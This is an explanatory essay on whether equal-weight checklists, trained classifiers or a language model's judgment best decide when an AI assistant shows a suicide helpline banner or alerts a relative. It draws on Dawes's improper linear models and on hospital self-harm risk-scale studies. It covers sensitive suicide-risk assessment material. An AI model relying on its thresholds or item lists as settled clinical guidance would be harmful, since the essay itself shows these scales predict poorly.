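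Better predictions do not necessarily lead to better decisions. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) notes that psychologists have compared clinicians' risk assessments with those of formulas, but that this alone does not show that patients do better when doctors follow guidelines instead of their own judgment. Two early critics of Dawes raised a related objection, that a correlation does not account for some errors doing more harm than others. Dawes replied that most social choices involve picking the best from a group, such as applicants for a fixed number of places, so a good ranking is what matters.

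That reply works better for admissions than for a helpline banner. Martin isn't competing with other users for a banner, so the provider has to decide whether his own conversation justifies one. A review team that can read only 200 conversations a day does have to choose some over others, as an admissions office does with applicants, so a good ranking is most of what it needs.

A formula can also beat expert judgment and still predict poorly. Dawes's admissions formula had a validity of 0.4, against the committee's 0.2, but a dean dismissed it with the remark that "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and that much of the rest may be unpredictable. He was right about which method to prefer. But a provider can also choose not to message Martin's sister at all, and a formula that easily beats an expert may still not be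 accurate enough to justify messaging her.

### Why the formulas win

Equal weights can match or beat expert judgment partly because they are applied consistently. A clinician may give a lot of weight to isolation in one conversation and hardly any in the next, because she is tired or because the previous case was alarming. In the studies Dawes reviewed, formulas fitted to the judges' own predictions usually did better than the judges, including 26 of the 29 clinical psychologists. Each formula copied a psychologist's average policy and applied it the same way every time. Kuncel and colleagues cite a review of such studies in which the judges' insight beyond a linear formula was typically close to zero.

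This advantage comes from applying the same procedure every time, so a more complicated procedure can have it too. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the whole literature on clinical and statistical prediction. Evidence that fixed rules beat clinicians therefore doesn't show that additive rules beat other fixed rules, such as trained classifiers.

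Another reason is that experts have already done the hardest part, identifying and coding the relevant features, before the scores are added. Dawes describes a study in which doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated each case's overall severity. Those ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival. Similarly, a clinician may contribute more to a wellbeing trigger by defining "stated plan" carefully than by giving her overall impression of each transcript.

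The random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, so a judge's particular weights seem to add little. Most of the success seems to have come from choosing good items and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the score.

### A worked example

The remaining reason is mathematical: near the best set of weights, even quite large errors in the weights reduce validity only slightly. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum".

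Take k items and standardise them, which means rescaling each to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let r₁ to rₖ be their correlations with the outcome, and let r̄ be the average correlation between pairs of items. The validity of their plain sum is

(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / √(k + k(k − 1)r̄)

The numerator is the sum of the items' correlations with the outcome. The denominator is the standard deviation of the total score. Each of the k items adds 1 to the variance of the total, and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs adds r̄ on average. The more the items correlate with one another, the larger the denominator and the lower the validity.

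Suppose three standardized items have correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 with the outcome, and every pair of items has a correlation of 0.2. The correlation between their unweighted sum and the outcome is 0.9 / √(3 + 6 × 0.2) = 0.9 / √4.2 = 0.44. The optimal weights are about 0.34, 0.21 and 0.09, which give the first item nearly four times the weight of the third, but they raise the correlation only to 0.47.

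The result depends on the items being roughly equally predictive. If the correlations are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 instead, equal weights give 0.34, while the first item alone gives 0.50. The other two items add no predictive information beyond the first, so giving them equal weight makes the score worse. A checklist with one strong sign and several weak ones may have the same problem.

Dawes's equal weights apply to standardised variables, which matters for Martin's checklist. Dawes warns that equal weights make no sense for test scores and grades unless both are first put on the same scale. Standardising gives a rare yes-or-no item more points than a common one. If a stated plan appears in 1% of conversations and a recent loss in 30%, their standard deviations are about 0.10 and 0.46, so Dawes's equal weights would give a stated plan about 4.6 times as many points as a recent loss.

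Martin's checklist gives each item one point. If isolation is as common as loss, the standardised version would give Martin 2 points for isolation and loss and Ruth 4.6 for her plan, and hopelessness would add the same amount to both. Ruth would then score higher without anyone estimating a weight from true cases. Burgess did well with raw points, so standardising isn't always necessary, but a provider can't cite Dawes's results to support a raw count when one of the items is very rare.

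### When learned weights start to pay

Optimal weights beat equal weights by definition, but nobody knows them. A provider has to estimate them from a sample, and the estimates partly reflect chance patterns in that sample. For the example with correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, we can work out roughly when the estimates become good enough to use.

The optimal weights explain 21.8% of the variance in the outcome and equal weights explain 19.3%, a difference of 0.025. Each quantity that a regression estimates from n cases adds about (1 − 0.218) / n to its squared error on new cases. Regression estimates three weights, and an equal-weight score needs only one estimate, to convert the total into a prediction. The two methods predict equally well when the error from regression's two extra estimates, 2 × 0.782 / n, equals 0.025, which happens at about 63 cases.

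Kuncel and colleagues use a more careful formula from a 1975 paper by Browne. It puts the break-even point at about 57 cases and gives these validities for weights learned from samples of different sizes:

| Cases used to learn the weights | Learned weights, on new cases | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 57 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
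| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

So 60 cases is a reasonable round figure for this example. It is also consistent with Dawes's rule of thumb that regression may need as many as 15 or 20 observations per item to beat unit weights, or 45 to 60 for three items. But in the example with one strong item and two weak ones, equal weights are so far from optimal that the rough calculation puts the break-even point at about a dozen cases.

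At the other extreme, learned weights can take a very long time to beat equal weights. Harford cites a 2009 study in which Victor DeMiguel and colleagues estimated that an investor with 50 assets would need about five centuries of data before learned weights reliably beat putting the same amount into each asset.

Researchers still disagree about whether simple weights or regression usually predicts better. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, drew small samples from large real and synthetic data sets, learned weights from each sample, and tested them on the full set. They recommended simple weights in almost every situation that a social scientist is likely to meet. Nelson (2018), in *Simpler Isn't Better*, found that ordinary regression predicted better than the simple alternatives in simulations designed to be more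 realistic. According to Lin and colleagues, equal weights predict better when the error in estimating the weights is larger than the true differences in importance. A provider can test this on its own data by learning weights from part of its labelled conversations and comparing the learned-weight and equal-weight scores on the rest.

Dawes recommends improper weights when there is no outcome to learn from, too. This may apply to emotional reliance, where reviewers have no agreed outcome to check against. He also describes how Denver officials choosing police ammunition disagreed about how much weight to give stopping power, serious injury and harm to bystanders. Two researchers suggested weighting the three equally, ballistics experts rated the bullets, and the city council accepted the result. Equal weights can settle such disagreements, but they are still a choice about what matters,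 and a provider should defend that choice.

### Why rare cases change the count

The example with 60 cases relies on an outcome that varies widely, as grades do. When the outcome is rare, a provider can have a huge sample and still know very little about the cases where it occurs.

Suppose reviewers label 10,000 conversations and 0.15% of them are true cases, the same rate as in OpenAI's estimate for weekly users. That gives 15 true cases and 9,985 non-cases. If an item is present in 6 of the true cases and 499 of the non-cases, the odds that it is present are 6 to 9 among true cases and 499 to 9,486 among non-cases, a ratio of about 12.7. If this were the only item, a logistic regression, the usual way to learn weights for a yes-or-no outcome, would use the logarithm of that ratio as its weight.

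The variance of that weight is approximately 1/6 + 1/9 + 1/499 + 1/9,486 = 0.280. The 15 true cases contribute about 99% of it. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5 to 36. Another 10,000 non-cases would barely change this range, while another 15 true cases would cut the variance almost in half.

If we apply the figure of 60 to true cases, which is only a rough guide, a provider would need to label about 40,000 randomly drawn conversations. It could label far fewer by searching for likely true cases, but a search tends to find the obvious ones, so the learned weights may be wrong for subtle cases. Unit weights avoid this estimation problem, although the provider still needs true cases to test whether the score works.

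### Checking Martin's checklist against the conditions

The favourable results for equal weights depend on four conditions: every item must be valid, it must be known whether each item raises or lowers risk, the items must not overlap much, and no interaction between them can be decisive. Martin's checklist does not fully meet most of these conditions.

An item is valid if it is more common among true cases than among non-cases. A stated plan is valid almost by definition, because the banner is meant for users who express thoughts of ending their lives. Recent loss and isolation are less certain, because many people tell an assistant that they have lost a job or live alone. A provider would have to check whether such remarks are more common among true cases. Including useless items makes the score less valid. In the three-item example, adding a fourth item unrelated to the outcome or the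 other items lowers the validity of the sum from 0.44 to 0.39.

The direction of all five items seems clear, provided that goodbyes to colleagues don't count. Some other items a provider might add would have a less obvious direction. Martin's care over the tone of his email might reassure a clinician, but somebody writing a final farewell could take the same care. If the provider scored the third item in the example in the wrong direction, the validity would fall to 0.31. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, assumed that the directions were known, so the success of random weights doesn't apply to items whose direction is a guess.

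Equal weights clearly fail when two items count the same fact, as Martin's job loss and isolation may. If the average correlation between the three items in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the validity of equal weights drops to 0.35, while optimal weights still reach 0.42. The simplest remedy is to merge the two items, in which case Martin would score 2 and see no banner.

Interactions between features are less of a problem for additive scores than people tend to expect. In Dawes's ellipse experiment, each ellipse's value was a sum of interactions, such as size multiplied by grayness. A plain sum of the three features still had a validity of 0.97, because more of each feature always meant a higher value. Similarly, if hopelessness and a goodbye each make the other more worrying, adding their points may understate the combined concern but will usually still rank conversations in roughly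 the right order.

Learning such an interaction can even make predictions worse. Suppose hopelessness and a goodbye together warranted 4 extra points in last year's conversations but warrant only 1 among this year's users. A score that adds 4 points is off by 3, while a score that ignores the interaction is off by 1. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, under their assumptions, a nonlinear pattern learned in one setting increases squared error in another if less than half of it carries over. But if the pattern is stable, leaving it out discards useful information.

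The condition fails badly when one fact makes the others irrelevant, as Ruth's plan does. Her conversation would be just as alarming if she had a busy social life and had lost nothing, but her unit-weighted score would then be lower, which would count against acting.

### The broken leg

Meehl recognised this exception. In his best-known example, an actuarial table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table. The table fails because broken legs are too rare to have appeared in its data.

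Recht's analysis explains why one of the few ways a clinician can outperform a checklist is to notice something it omits. If we judge predictions by their average success, the best prediction for any combination of items is based on how often the outcome occurs among people with that combination. Martin's five items have 32 possible combinations. With enough cases and a stable population, we can estimate the rate for each one statistically, and a clinician can't improve on those estimates unless she notices something beyond the five items. Recht argues that judging by average success makes the contest somewhat rigged, because the individual user cares about what happens to him and not about the average.

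Meehl accepted that a clinician may notice something unusual about a case, but he did not conclude that clinicians should overrule a formula whenever a case feels special. He wrote that "we can check up on him actuarially", by counting how often such guesses are right. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that experts could start from the formula's result, make only limited adjustments, and write down their reasons each time, so that someone can later compare the adjusted predictions with the originals.

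A statement such as "I'm going to do it tonight" is easier to handle than a broken leg, because a provider can anticipate it. The provider can add a separate rule that triggers the intervention whatever the total, and use the additive score only for the remaining conversations. This also makes people less likely to reject the score over obvious errors. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made such errors, even though no clinician had been shown to do better overall. Failing to intervene when a user had a plan for tonight, because they scored only 1 point, would deserve stronger criticism than the hospital's formula received.

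The provider still has to decide how wide to make the exception. Ruth said that she had a plan, not that she would act on it tonight, so a rule that requires a time would miss her. A rule that covers every stated plan would include her, but also some people describing a plan they had years ago. For a banner, the wider rule seems clearly right, since a false alarm does so little harm. For a message to a relative, a provider might use the wider rule to send the conversation to a reviewer, who would find out whether the plan is current.

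## When additive scores fail in suicide-risk assessment

Additive scores have done much worse in hospitals than in Dawes's comparisons. Emergency department staff often use a short scale to classify patients who have harmed themselves as low or high risk, for example. When researchers followed such patients to see who came back, SAD PERSONS, the scale that Campbell criticised, predicted this about as well as guessing.

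In these studies, self-harm means deliberately injuring or poisoning oneself, whatever the motive. Most of them test how well a scale predicts whether a patient will return to hospital with another episode within six months, whereas deciding when to show a helpline banner only requires detecting how someone is doing now. A provider can still learn a lot from these studies, because some of the scales failed for reasons that would also make a detector fail.

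### Four scales and 4,000 hospital visits

*Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide* (Steeg, Quinlivan and colleagues, 2018) applied four scales to 4,000 episodes of self-harm that English hospitals recorded between 2010 and 2012. Another episode followed within six months in 28% of cases, and suicide followed in 18.

The Manchester Self-Harm Rule has four items: earlier self-harm, past psychiatric treatment, current psychiatric treatment and one detail of the present episode. The ReACT Self-Harm Rule also has four: self-harm in the past year, living alone or being homeless, current psychiatric treatment and one detail of the present episode. Under either rule, any one item puts a patient above low risk. SAD PERSONS and its modified version have ten items each, and a patient needs at least 5 points on the original or 6 on the modified version to be rated above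 low risk. In the table, "flagged" means anything above low risk.

| Scale | Flagged, of 1,133 episodes followed by another | Flagged, of 2,867 other episodes | AUC for repeat self-harm | Flagged, of 18 episodes followed by suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester rule | 98% | 85% | 0.71 | 16 |
| ReACT rule | 94% | 77% | 0.71 | 14 |
| SAD PERSONS | 31% | 29% | 0.51 | 6 |
| Modified SAD PERSONS | 10% | 11% | 0.49 | 3 |

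SAD PERSONS flagged almost the same share of patients who came back as of those who did not, so a high total gave staff almost no information about who would come back. The Manchester rule caught nearly everyone who came back because it flagged nearly all patients.

The Manchester rule flagged 16 of the 18 episodes that preceded a suicide, but it also flagged 89% of the other episodes. Suicide followed 0.46% of the episodes it flagged and 0.44% of those it didn't. These rates are practically the same, although 18 deaths are too few to measure the difference precisely.

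The incomplete records may have made SAD PERSONS look less accurate than it is. Only 2% of cases had data for all ten items, so Steeg and colleagues had to use substitutes for some items and estimate many missing answers statistically. Among patients assessed by a psychiatrist, the AUC of SAD PERSONS was higher, at 0.61. But in a smaller study where clinicians collected the items during their assessments, it was still only 0.55.

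There was also no obviously better scale for these hospitals to use. Quinlivan, Cooper and colleagues (2016), in *Which are the most useful scales for predicting repeat self-harm?*, reviewed eight studies of 11 scales, covering 98,600 hospital presentations. Sensitivity ranged from 6% to 97%, and highly sensitive scales tended to have a low PPV. They concluded that no scale was good enough for routine use and that staff should use scales only alongside a proper assessment.

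### Why SAD PERSONS did no better than guessing

The smaller study covered 483 episodes of self-harm at five English hospitals. In 145 cases (30%), another episode followed within six months. In *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items in the prediction of repetition*, Taylor, Steeg and colleagues (2020) reanalysed its data to examine the scales item by item.

Most SAD PERSONS items made hardly any difference to how often patients came back. The rate was 29% for patients with depression and for those without social support, and 30% for those with a physical illness and for those with an organised plan, all close to the overall rate. Men came back slightly less often than women, although being male adds a point to the score. The only clearly useful item was a previous suicide attempt, as 38% of patients with one came back.

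We can calculate from Taylor and colleagues' published counts that patients who came back scored only about 0.3 points more on the ten items than patients who didn't. The item for a previous attempt accounts for about 0.22 of that difference, and the other nine mostly add noise. This is the dilution described in the previous section, but much greater than with one useless item among four.

The modified version includes an item for a serious or organised attempt, and only 5 of the 36 patients with that item (14%) came back. This low rate doesn't show that such an attempt signals lower risk, because staff may well have admitted these patients to hospital or watched them closely, and that care may have prevented another episode. The same could be true of the organised plan, which only 27 patients had.

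SAD PERSONS was also used for a purpose it wasn't designed for. It began as a training tool, and some of its items, such as being male, are better known as risk factors for death by suicide than for another hospital visit. A provider that used warning signs from a suicide-prevention leaflet to detect, say, emotional reliance on an assistant would make the same mistake.

### A new scale from the best items

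Taylor and colleagues also tried to build a better scale. They calculated the AUC of every item in five scales, including a 30-item questionnaire about impulsiveness, and combined the best item from each scale with equal weights, which is close to what Dawes recommended.

The best items from two of the scales were nearly the same, since both concerned past psychiatric care, so the researchers replaced one with the patient's stated intention to harm themselves again. The paper describes the result as a five-item scale but names only four items:

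- prior psychiatric treatment
- self-harm in the last year
- stated future intent
- "lots of extraneous thought", from the impulsiveness questionnaire

The new scale had an AUC of 0.56, although the researchers had expected it to predict better than the existing items. Prior psychiatric treatment alone had an AUC of 0.65. Clinicians' ratings of the chance of another episode, from 1 to 10, had an AUC of 0.74, and patients' ratings of themselves had an AUC of 0.71. Taylor and colleagues concluded that risk scales should have little role in managing people who have self-harmed.

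This result is weaker evidence against equal weights than it appears, because the scale had a threshold of one point, so anyone with a single item counted as high risk. Its sensitivity was 92.7% and its specificity 21.3%, so it flagged about 83% of patients.

With a threshold of one, an additive score flags every patient who shows any sign. It treats a patient with one point the same as a patient with four, so adding the points makes no difference. It also flags at least as many patients as its most common sign does. About half of the patients reported lots of extraneous thought, and the score classified all of them as high risk on that basis alone.

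### Was the full sum ever tested?

The paper doesn't specify whether the AUC of 0.56 describes the full range of totals or only the split at one cutoff, but the arithmetic strongly suggests the split. The AUC of a test with only two possible results is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, here (0.927 + 0.213) / 2 = 0.57. The confidence interval, 0.52 to 0.60, is also about as narrow as those for single yes-or-no items, while the interval for SAD PERSONS is wider.

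If that's right, Taylor and colleagues never reported how well the sum predicts, but we can get some idea from the items. Prior psychiatric treatment was present in 86% of the patients who came back and 55% of the others, so it added an average of 0.31 more points to the first group's scores. The other three named items add about 0.25, 0.14 and 0.18 to that difference, for a total of about 0.88 points.

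That 0.88 lead is the sum of the gaps between the two groups at thresholds 1, 2, 3 and 4, because a person's total equals the number of thresholds they reach. At threshold 1, the gap is 0.927 − 0.787 = 0.14. The remaining 0.74 is spread over three thresholds, so at least one of them must have a gap of about 0.25 or more, which corresponds to an AUC of at least 0.62. Using that threshold alone would therefore have beaten the published result.

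This makes the choice of threshold puzzling. The researchers say they chose the threshold with the largest product of sensitivity and specificity, but its product is 0.20, and a gap of 0.25 implies a product of at least 0.25. An unnamed fifth item, missing answers or a misprint might explain the discrepancy, but nobody should treat 0.56 as the best result possible with these items.

Results for the Manchester rule support this suspicion. By the same calculation, patients who came back scored about 0.93 points higher on its four items than those who did not, only slightly more than the 0.88-point difference on the new scale. The first analysis of these patients, published in 2017, found an AUC of 0.72 for the Manchester rule's full score. At the rule's official threshold of one item, the AUC is 0.59. The new scale's full sum would probably also have had an AUC of about 0.7.

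The same gap appears among the 4,000 episodes. Steeg and colleagues say their AUCs are based on the published cut-offs, but 98% sensitivity and 15% specificity would give the Manchester rule an AUC of 0.57. They report 0.71, which only makes sense for the full score.

Comparing every method both ways is also fairer, because a rating from 1 to 10 can sort patients into more ranks than a yes-or-no item can.

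| Method, in the same 483 episodes | AUC, full range | AUC, one threshold |
|---|---|---|
| New equal-weight scale | apparently not reported | 0.57 |
| Prior psychiatric treatment | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Manchester rule, threshold of 1 item | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Patients' own rating, threshold of 6 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Clinicians' rating, threshold of 6 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Overlap between the items probably also worsened performance. If the four named items were independent, only about 7% of patients would have had none of them, but about 17% had none. The items tend to occur in the same people, which is unsurprising when two of them are psychiatric treatment and recent self-harm. But the Manchester rule's items overlap at least as much, and its full score performed well enough, so the threshold seems to have been the main cause of the poor performance.

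Taylor and colleagues checked their result in two further ways, but neither was conclusive. In one, they tested the scale on a random half of the patients they had used to build it, and got 0.56 again. This doesn't validate the scale, because they had already used those patients' data to choose the items. But reusing patients normally makes a scale look better than it is, so it can't explain a poor result.

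They also ran a program that searches for the best sequence of yes-or-no splits among all the items. It selected only prior psychiatric treatment, and they report that no combination did better. But the Manchester rule contains that item plus three others, and its full score had a higher AUC in the same patients. With only 145 repeat episodes, such a search can easily miss several small improvements that would add up.

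Providers should look at the results for every possible total before choosing a threshold. An "any sign present" rule makes sense for signs that would each justify the intervention alone, such as Ruth's plan. Martin's checklist would be nearly useless with a threshold of one, because anyone who mentioned a redundancy or an evening alone would see the banner.

### Why the clinicians did better

The previous section reported that formulas usually match or beat experts, but clinicians came out ahead here. Part of the explanation is that they didn't beat every formula. In the 2017 analysis, their ratings were significantly better than both versions of SAD PERSONS and the impulsiveness questionnaire, but did not differ significantly from the full Manchester and ReACT scores. The clinicians beat poor scales and roughly tied with decent ones, which is fairly close to what the large reviews found.

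The clinicians also had more information than the scales used, which was not the case in Meehl's comparisons. They had usually spent about an hour with the patient, and could hear how the patient talked about the future and ask what had changed since the last episode. No choice of weights could add this information to a formula with four or ten items.

The patients' ratings also support this conclusion. Patients had no training in risk assessment but did nearly as well as the clinicians. Both groups knew the person, and the clinicians had presumably learned much of what they knew by asking.

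The clinicians may have been better than their AUC suggests. If a nurse rated someone as high risk and then arranged extra support that worked, her rating would count as a mistake. But the five hospitals had a particular interest in self-harm, so their staff may have been better at judging risk than most. The study also left out people who were too unwell to take part or didn't speak English.

Clinicians' ratings are still not accurate enough for serious decisions. Of the 228 patients they rated 6 or higher, 107 (47%) came back, as did 38 patients they rated lower. The 47% is a modest improvement on the 30% rate among all patients. If mental health professionals can predict no better than this after an hour with a patient, a provider should be very sceptical of anyone who promises to predict a user's next six months from a chat.

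### Asking the person

The patients gave their ratings by answering a single question about how likely they were to harm themselves again within six months. Their answers ranked them by risk about as well as the full score of the best four-item rule. An assistant can also ask its user a question, whereas a hospital scale filled in from the notes uses only what is already recorded.

Martin wrote that he couldn't see any of it getting better, and it is unclear what he meant. Adding a sixth item to the score or improving its weights would do little to resolve this, because the conversation so far is ambiguous. The assistant could ask him whether he has had thoughts of ending his life. His answer would be new evidence about what the score is meant to estimate, and the question would also show him that he can talk about such thoughts.

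This suggests that the provider could use a low threshold of 2 points to have the assistant ask a direct question instead of showing the banner. The answer would then count for much more than the items that prompted the question. The provider would have to test this, since the hospital study doesn't show that it would work. The patients in that study had just been treated for self-harm, were talking to a clinician in person, and had agreed to take part in research. Someone who came to an app for help with an email might find the same question absurd or intrusive, especially if he gets it every time he sounds gloomy.

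A "no" is also weaker evidence than a "yes". Of the 257 patients who rated their own risk at 5 or lower, 44 (17%) came back. Some will have been sincerely mistaken, because people can't foresee how they will feel in four months. Others may have had reasons to play down their risk. A user has an obvious reason to do so if he knows that his answer could lead to a message to his sister. So if Ruth states a plan and then denies that she is in danger, her denial shouldn't cancel the flag.

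People sometimes tell an assistant what they hide from everyone else, as Sophie Rottenberg did. A provider that wants honest answers should probably tell users what each answer can trigger, and keep the first response mild.

### The English guideline and its critics

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises staff, in its current self-harm guideline from September 2022, not to use risk scales to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. The guideline also rules out sorting patients into low, medium and high risk for these purposes, even when a clinician does it without a scale.

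Little research supported this advice. NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) includes only two studies, which compared risk assessments by different kinds of staff, such as nurses and psychiatrists. The review acknowledges that neither study met its inclusion criteria, because neither compared using a risk assessment with not using one. The committee based most of its recommendations on its members' experience.

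Committee members were mainly concerned that hospitals would use a low score as a reason to turn someone away, because they had seen services offer some treatments only to patients in the "high" category. They also worried that a category makes risk look fixed when it can change quickly, so staff might miss a new danger. They accepted that a scale can remind staff what to ask, but judged that the harms outweighed this benefit.

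Withholding help because of a low score is especially dangerous, since so many repeat episodes come from patients outside the high-risk group. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict suicide risk*, a summary of the research against scales, reports that restricting interventions to high-risk patients would prevent fewer than a fifth of repeat episodes. It also reports that current machine-learning algorithms aren't accurate enough to decide who gets treatment.

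The advice originally covered people who have self-harmed. In 2025, NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* extended it to everyone under the care of mental health practitioners in England. *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2026) calls this extension poor practice because NHS England did not commission a new evidence review for the wider population.

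Seyedsalehi and Fazel's criticism of NICE is more fundamental. The committee looked for studies of what happens to patients when a service uses a tool, and left out a large body of research on how accurately the tools predict. Studies of patient outcomes like these are rare throughout medicine, and the two NICE ended up with didn't answer the question. Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept that denial of care is a danger, but point out that clinicians without a tool can also deny care, and that nobody has shown that tools make it more common. They also object that the committee saw no need to recommend further research.

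Seyedsalehi and Fazel seem right about the process, but if NICE had included the accuracy studies, SAD PERSONS would have looked worse. Newer tools such as OxSATS are a stronger reason to reopen the question. OxSATS is a statistical model, published in 2023, that estimates the risk of suicide after someone seeks care for self-harm. It combines several variables in a formula fitted to data, so the failure of a ten-point count like SAD PERSONS tells us little about it. Seyedsalehi and Fazel give no accuracy figures for OxSATS, and they don't want services to adopt any tool before testing it on new patients and studying its effects.

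Fazel declares that he helped develop the OxRisk tools, which include OxSATS, while Seyedsalehi declares no competing interests. The research on the other side is tied to the guidelines through Navneet Kapur. He co-wrote the studies by Steeg, Taylor and Quinlivan and both studies in the NICE review, and he chaired the group that developed an earlier NICE guideline on self-harm. These connections are normal in a small field, but they are a good reason to look at the data rather than count each side's papers.

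American guidance is less strict. Seyedsalehi and Fazel describe a 2024 guideline from the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Defense that treats screening with validated tools as an important part of routine care. The guideline also says that nobody yet knows whether prediction models reduce suicide or self-harm. A large American trial is now comparing suicide attempts with and without such a model, the kind of evidence both sides of the English dispute lack.

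### What carries over to a helpline banner

The strongest argument in the NICE review is about rationing. A hospital has a limited number of appointments, so giving one to a high scorer means somebody else can't have it. But an assistant can show Martin a banner with a phone number without taking anything away from Ruth.

But a provider could easily create the same problem by treating a low total as a sign of safety. If it trained the assistant to mention a helpline only when the checklist reaches 3, Ruth, who has a plan but scores 2, would get less help than if there were no checklist. The score should therefore only be used to add help. The assistant should respond to what Ruth wrote whatever her total is, and anyone should be able to find a helpline without being flagged. The University of Manchester summary includes a similar proposal from 1998, to offer a basic intervention to everyone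 who has self-harmed and use risk assessment only to identify people who might benefit from more.

The warning about fixed categories applies almost unchanged to AI assistants. A user who is cheerful at six o'clock may not be at midnight, so the provider should rescore the conversation after every message and never store a "low risk" label on an account.

The accuracy figures apply less well to AI assistants. Having an organised plan did not help predict another hospital visit, at least among the 27 patients with such a plan, but it is close to conclusive evidence of suicidal thoughts, which are all a banner has to detect.

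The patients were also much more alike than the users of an assistant. About three quarters of the episodes involved someone who had self-harmed before, so a history of self-harm could do little to tell the patients apart. Most chatbot users are not in a crisis, and hopelessness might be far more useful for identifying those who are than it was for telling emergency patients apart. This is a reason to test Martin's checklist on conversations rather than assume it will do as badly as SAD PERSONS, but it isn't evidence that the checklist works.

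The hospital evidence is much more relevant to a message to Martin's sister, because that message would be sent out of concern about what he may do next. Neither a checklist total nor a reviewer's rating on a ten-point scale would be reliable enough on its own to justify sending it. A clear statement of intent from Martin would be a better reason to send it, preferably after someone has asked him about it.

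If the score decides which conversations human reviewers have time to read, it again rations care, as it did in the hospitals that worried the NICE committee. Users who score below the threshold need another way to reach a person, such as a way to request one directly.

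## Choosing between a checklist, a trained classifier and a language model's judgment

A nurse who fills in a hospital scale has usually met the patient and can find many of the answers in the records. For Martin's checklist, a model has to read his conversation and decide whether each of the five items is present before ordinary code can add up the score. So even a score whose weights are all 1 depends on a learned model when the evidence is text.

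Suppose the model marks 90% of the items that are truly present, wrongly marks 5% of those that are absent, and its mistakes are independent. If Martin truly has three items, his total reaches 3 only about 75% of the time. A conversation with no warning signs gets at least one false point 23% of the time, but three or more only about 0.1% of the time. A threshold of 3 therefore keeps nearly all isolated marking errors from triggering the banner, but about a quarter of users who only just qualify won't see it.

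Real marking errors won't be independent. A model that mistakes a short story for a confession may mark hopelessness, a stated plan and a goodbye all at once, which is enough to trigger a banner.

Weighting the items differently doesn't make up for missing one, either. If the model overlooks the one sentence where Ruth mentions her plan, she scores only for hopelessness, which is 1 point under unit weights and 2 under the learned weights, well below both thresholds. A provider should probably put more effort into helping the model recognise a stated plan than into deciding how many points the plan is worth.

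### Four designs for the same conversation

The checklist and the trained classifier use the same marks and differ only in the points they assign to them. Martin sees the banner under unit weights, whereas Ruth sees it under the learned weights from the first section.

The third design is a trained classifier, which has no list of items. The provider takes a small language model, shows it thousands of labelled conversations, and adjusts it until it gives true cases a high probability. The classifier may well miss Ruth, who mentions her plan in one sentence of a long chat about recipes, if few of its training conversations were like hers.

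The fourth design relies on a single verdict from a large language model, as in the study of the AI therapist Ash. Developers need labelled cases to test it, but not to build it. The model would very likely flag Ruth, but its verdict on Martin could depend on a few words in the prompt.

| | Items, unit weights | Items, learned weights | Trained classifier | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
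| True cases needed to build it | None | Roughly 15 to 20 per item | Probably hundreds or more | None |
| Typical error | Counts a plan the same as a lonely evening | Copies chance patterns from a small sample | Misses kinds of case that were rare in training | Applies a standard that nobody has written down |
| Running cost | One or more model calls | The same | Usually the lowest | One model call |
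| What staff can inspect | The items marked | The items and their points | A probability | A verdict, perhaps with a written reason |
| Effect of changing the underlying model | The marks shift | The marks shift and the weights may no longer fit | None until someone retrains it | Any verdict may change |

### What prediction from health records can tell us

Most research on trained models in this field is about a different task, predicting later suicide or self-harm from health records. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. The models' sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and their specificity from 91% to 95%, and the researchers judged them no better than the older risk scales.

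The 82% comes from case-control studies, in which researchers pick people who harmed themselves and compare them with people who didn't. This design tends to exaggerate accuracy. In cohort studies, which follow everyone in a group, sensitivity was 45% or 46%, so the models rated as low risk more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide.

The choice of threshold explains part of that result. When a study reported several thresholds, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flags the top 5% of patients. If the outcome is rare, flagging only 5% of patients nearly guarantees a specificity of about 95%, but it lowers sensitivity. A lower threshold would have caught more cases and raised more false alarms.

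The comparison with older scales is also weaker than it sounds, because it relies on earlier reviews of those scales and not on studies that tried both methods on the same patients. For predicting self-harm, the machine-learning models had a combined AUC of 0.80 in cohort studies, compared with 0.51 for SAD PERSONS in English hospitals. But the English patients had all just harmed themselves, which made them harder to tell apart than the broader groups in many of the machine-learning studies, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

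Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) were more hopeful about much of the same field in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. They found 167 models, but researchers had tested only 14 of them on new groups of patients, and five of those 14 predicted well in the new groups. Nav Kapur co-wrote Spittal's review and Seena Fazel co-wrote this one, so the dispute over the English guideline continues in the two reviews.

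Seyedsalehi and colleagues rated every development study at high risk of bias. The models had a median of 137 people with the outcome, 150 candidate predictors, and fewer than two outcomes per candidate predictor, whereas Dawes thought regression might need 15 or 20 observations for each. While building 41 of the models, researchers had also altered the mix of cases so that the outcome looked more common than it was, and they corrected the resulting probabilities for only one. A provider that trains a classifier on a sample in which half the cases are crises will have the same problem.

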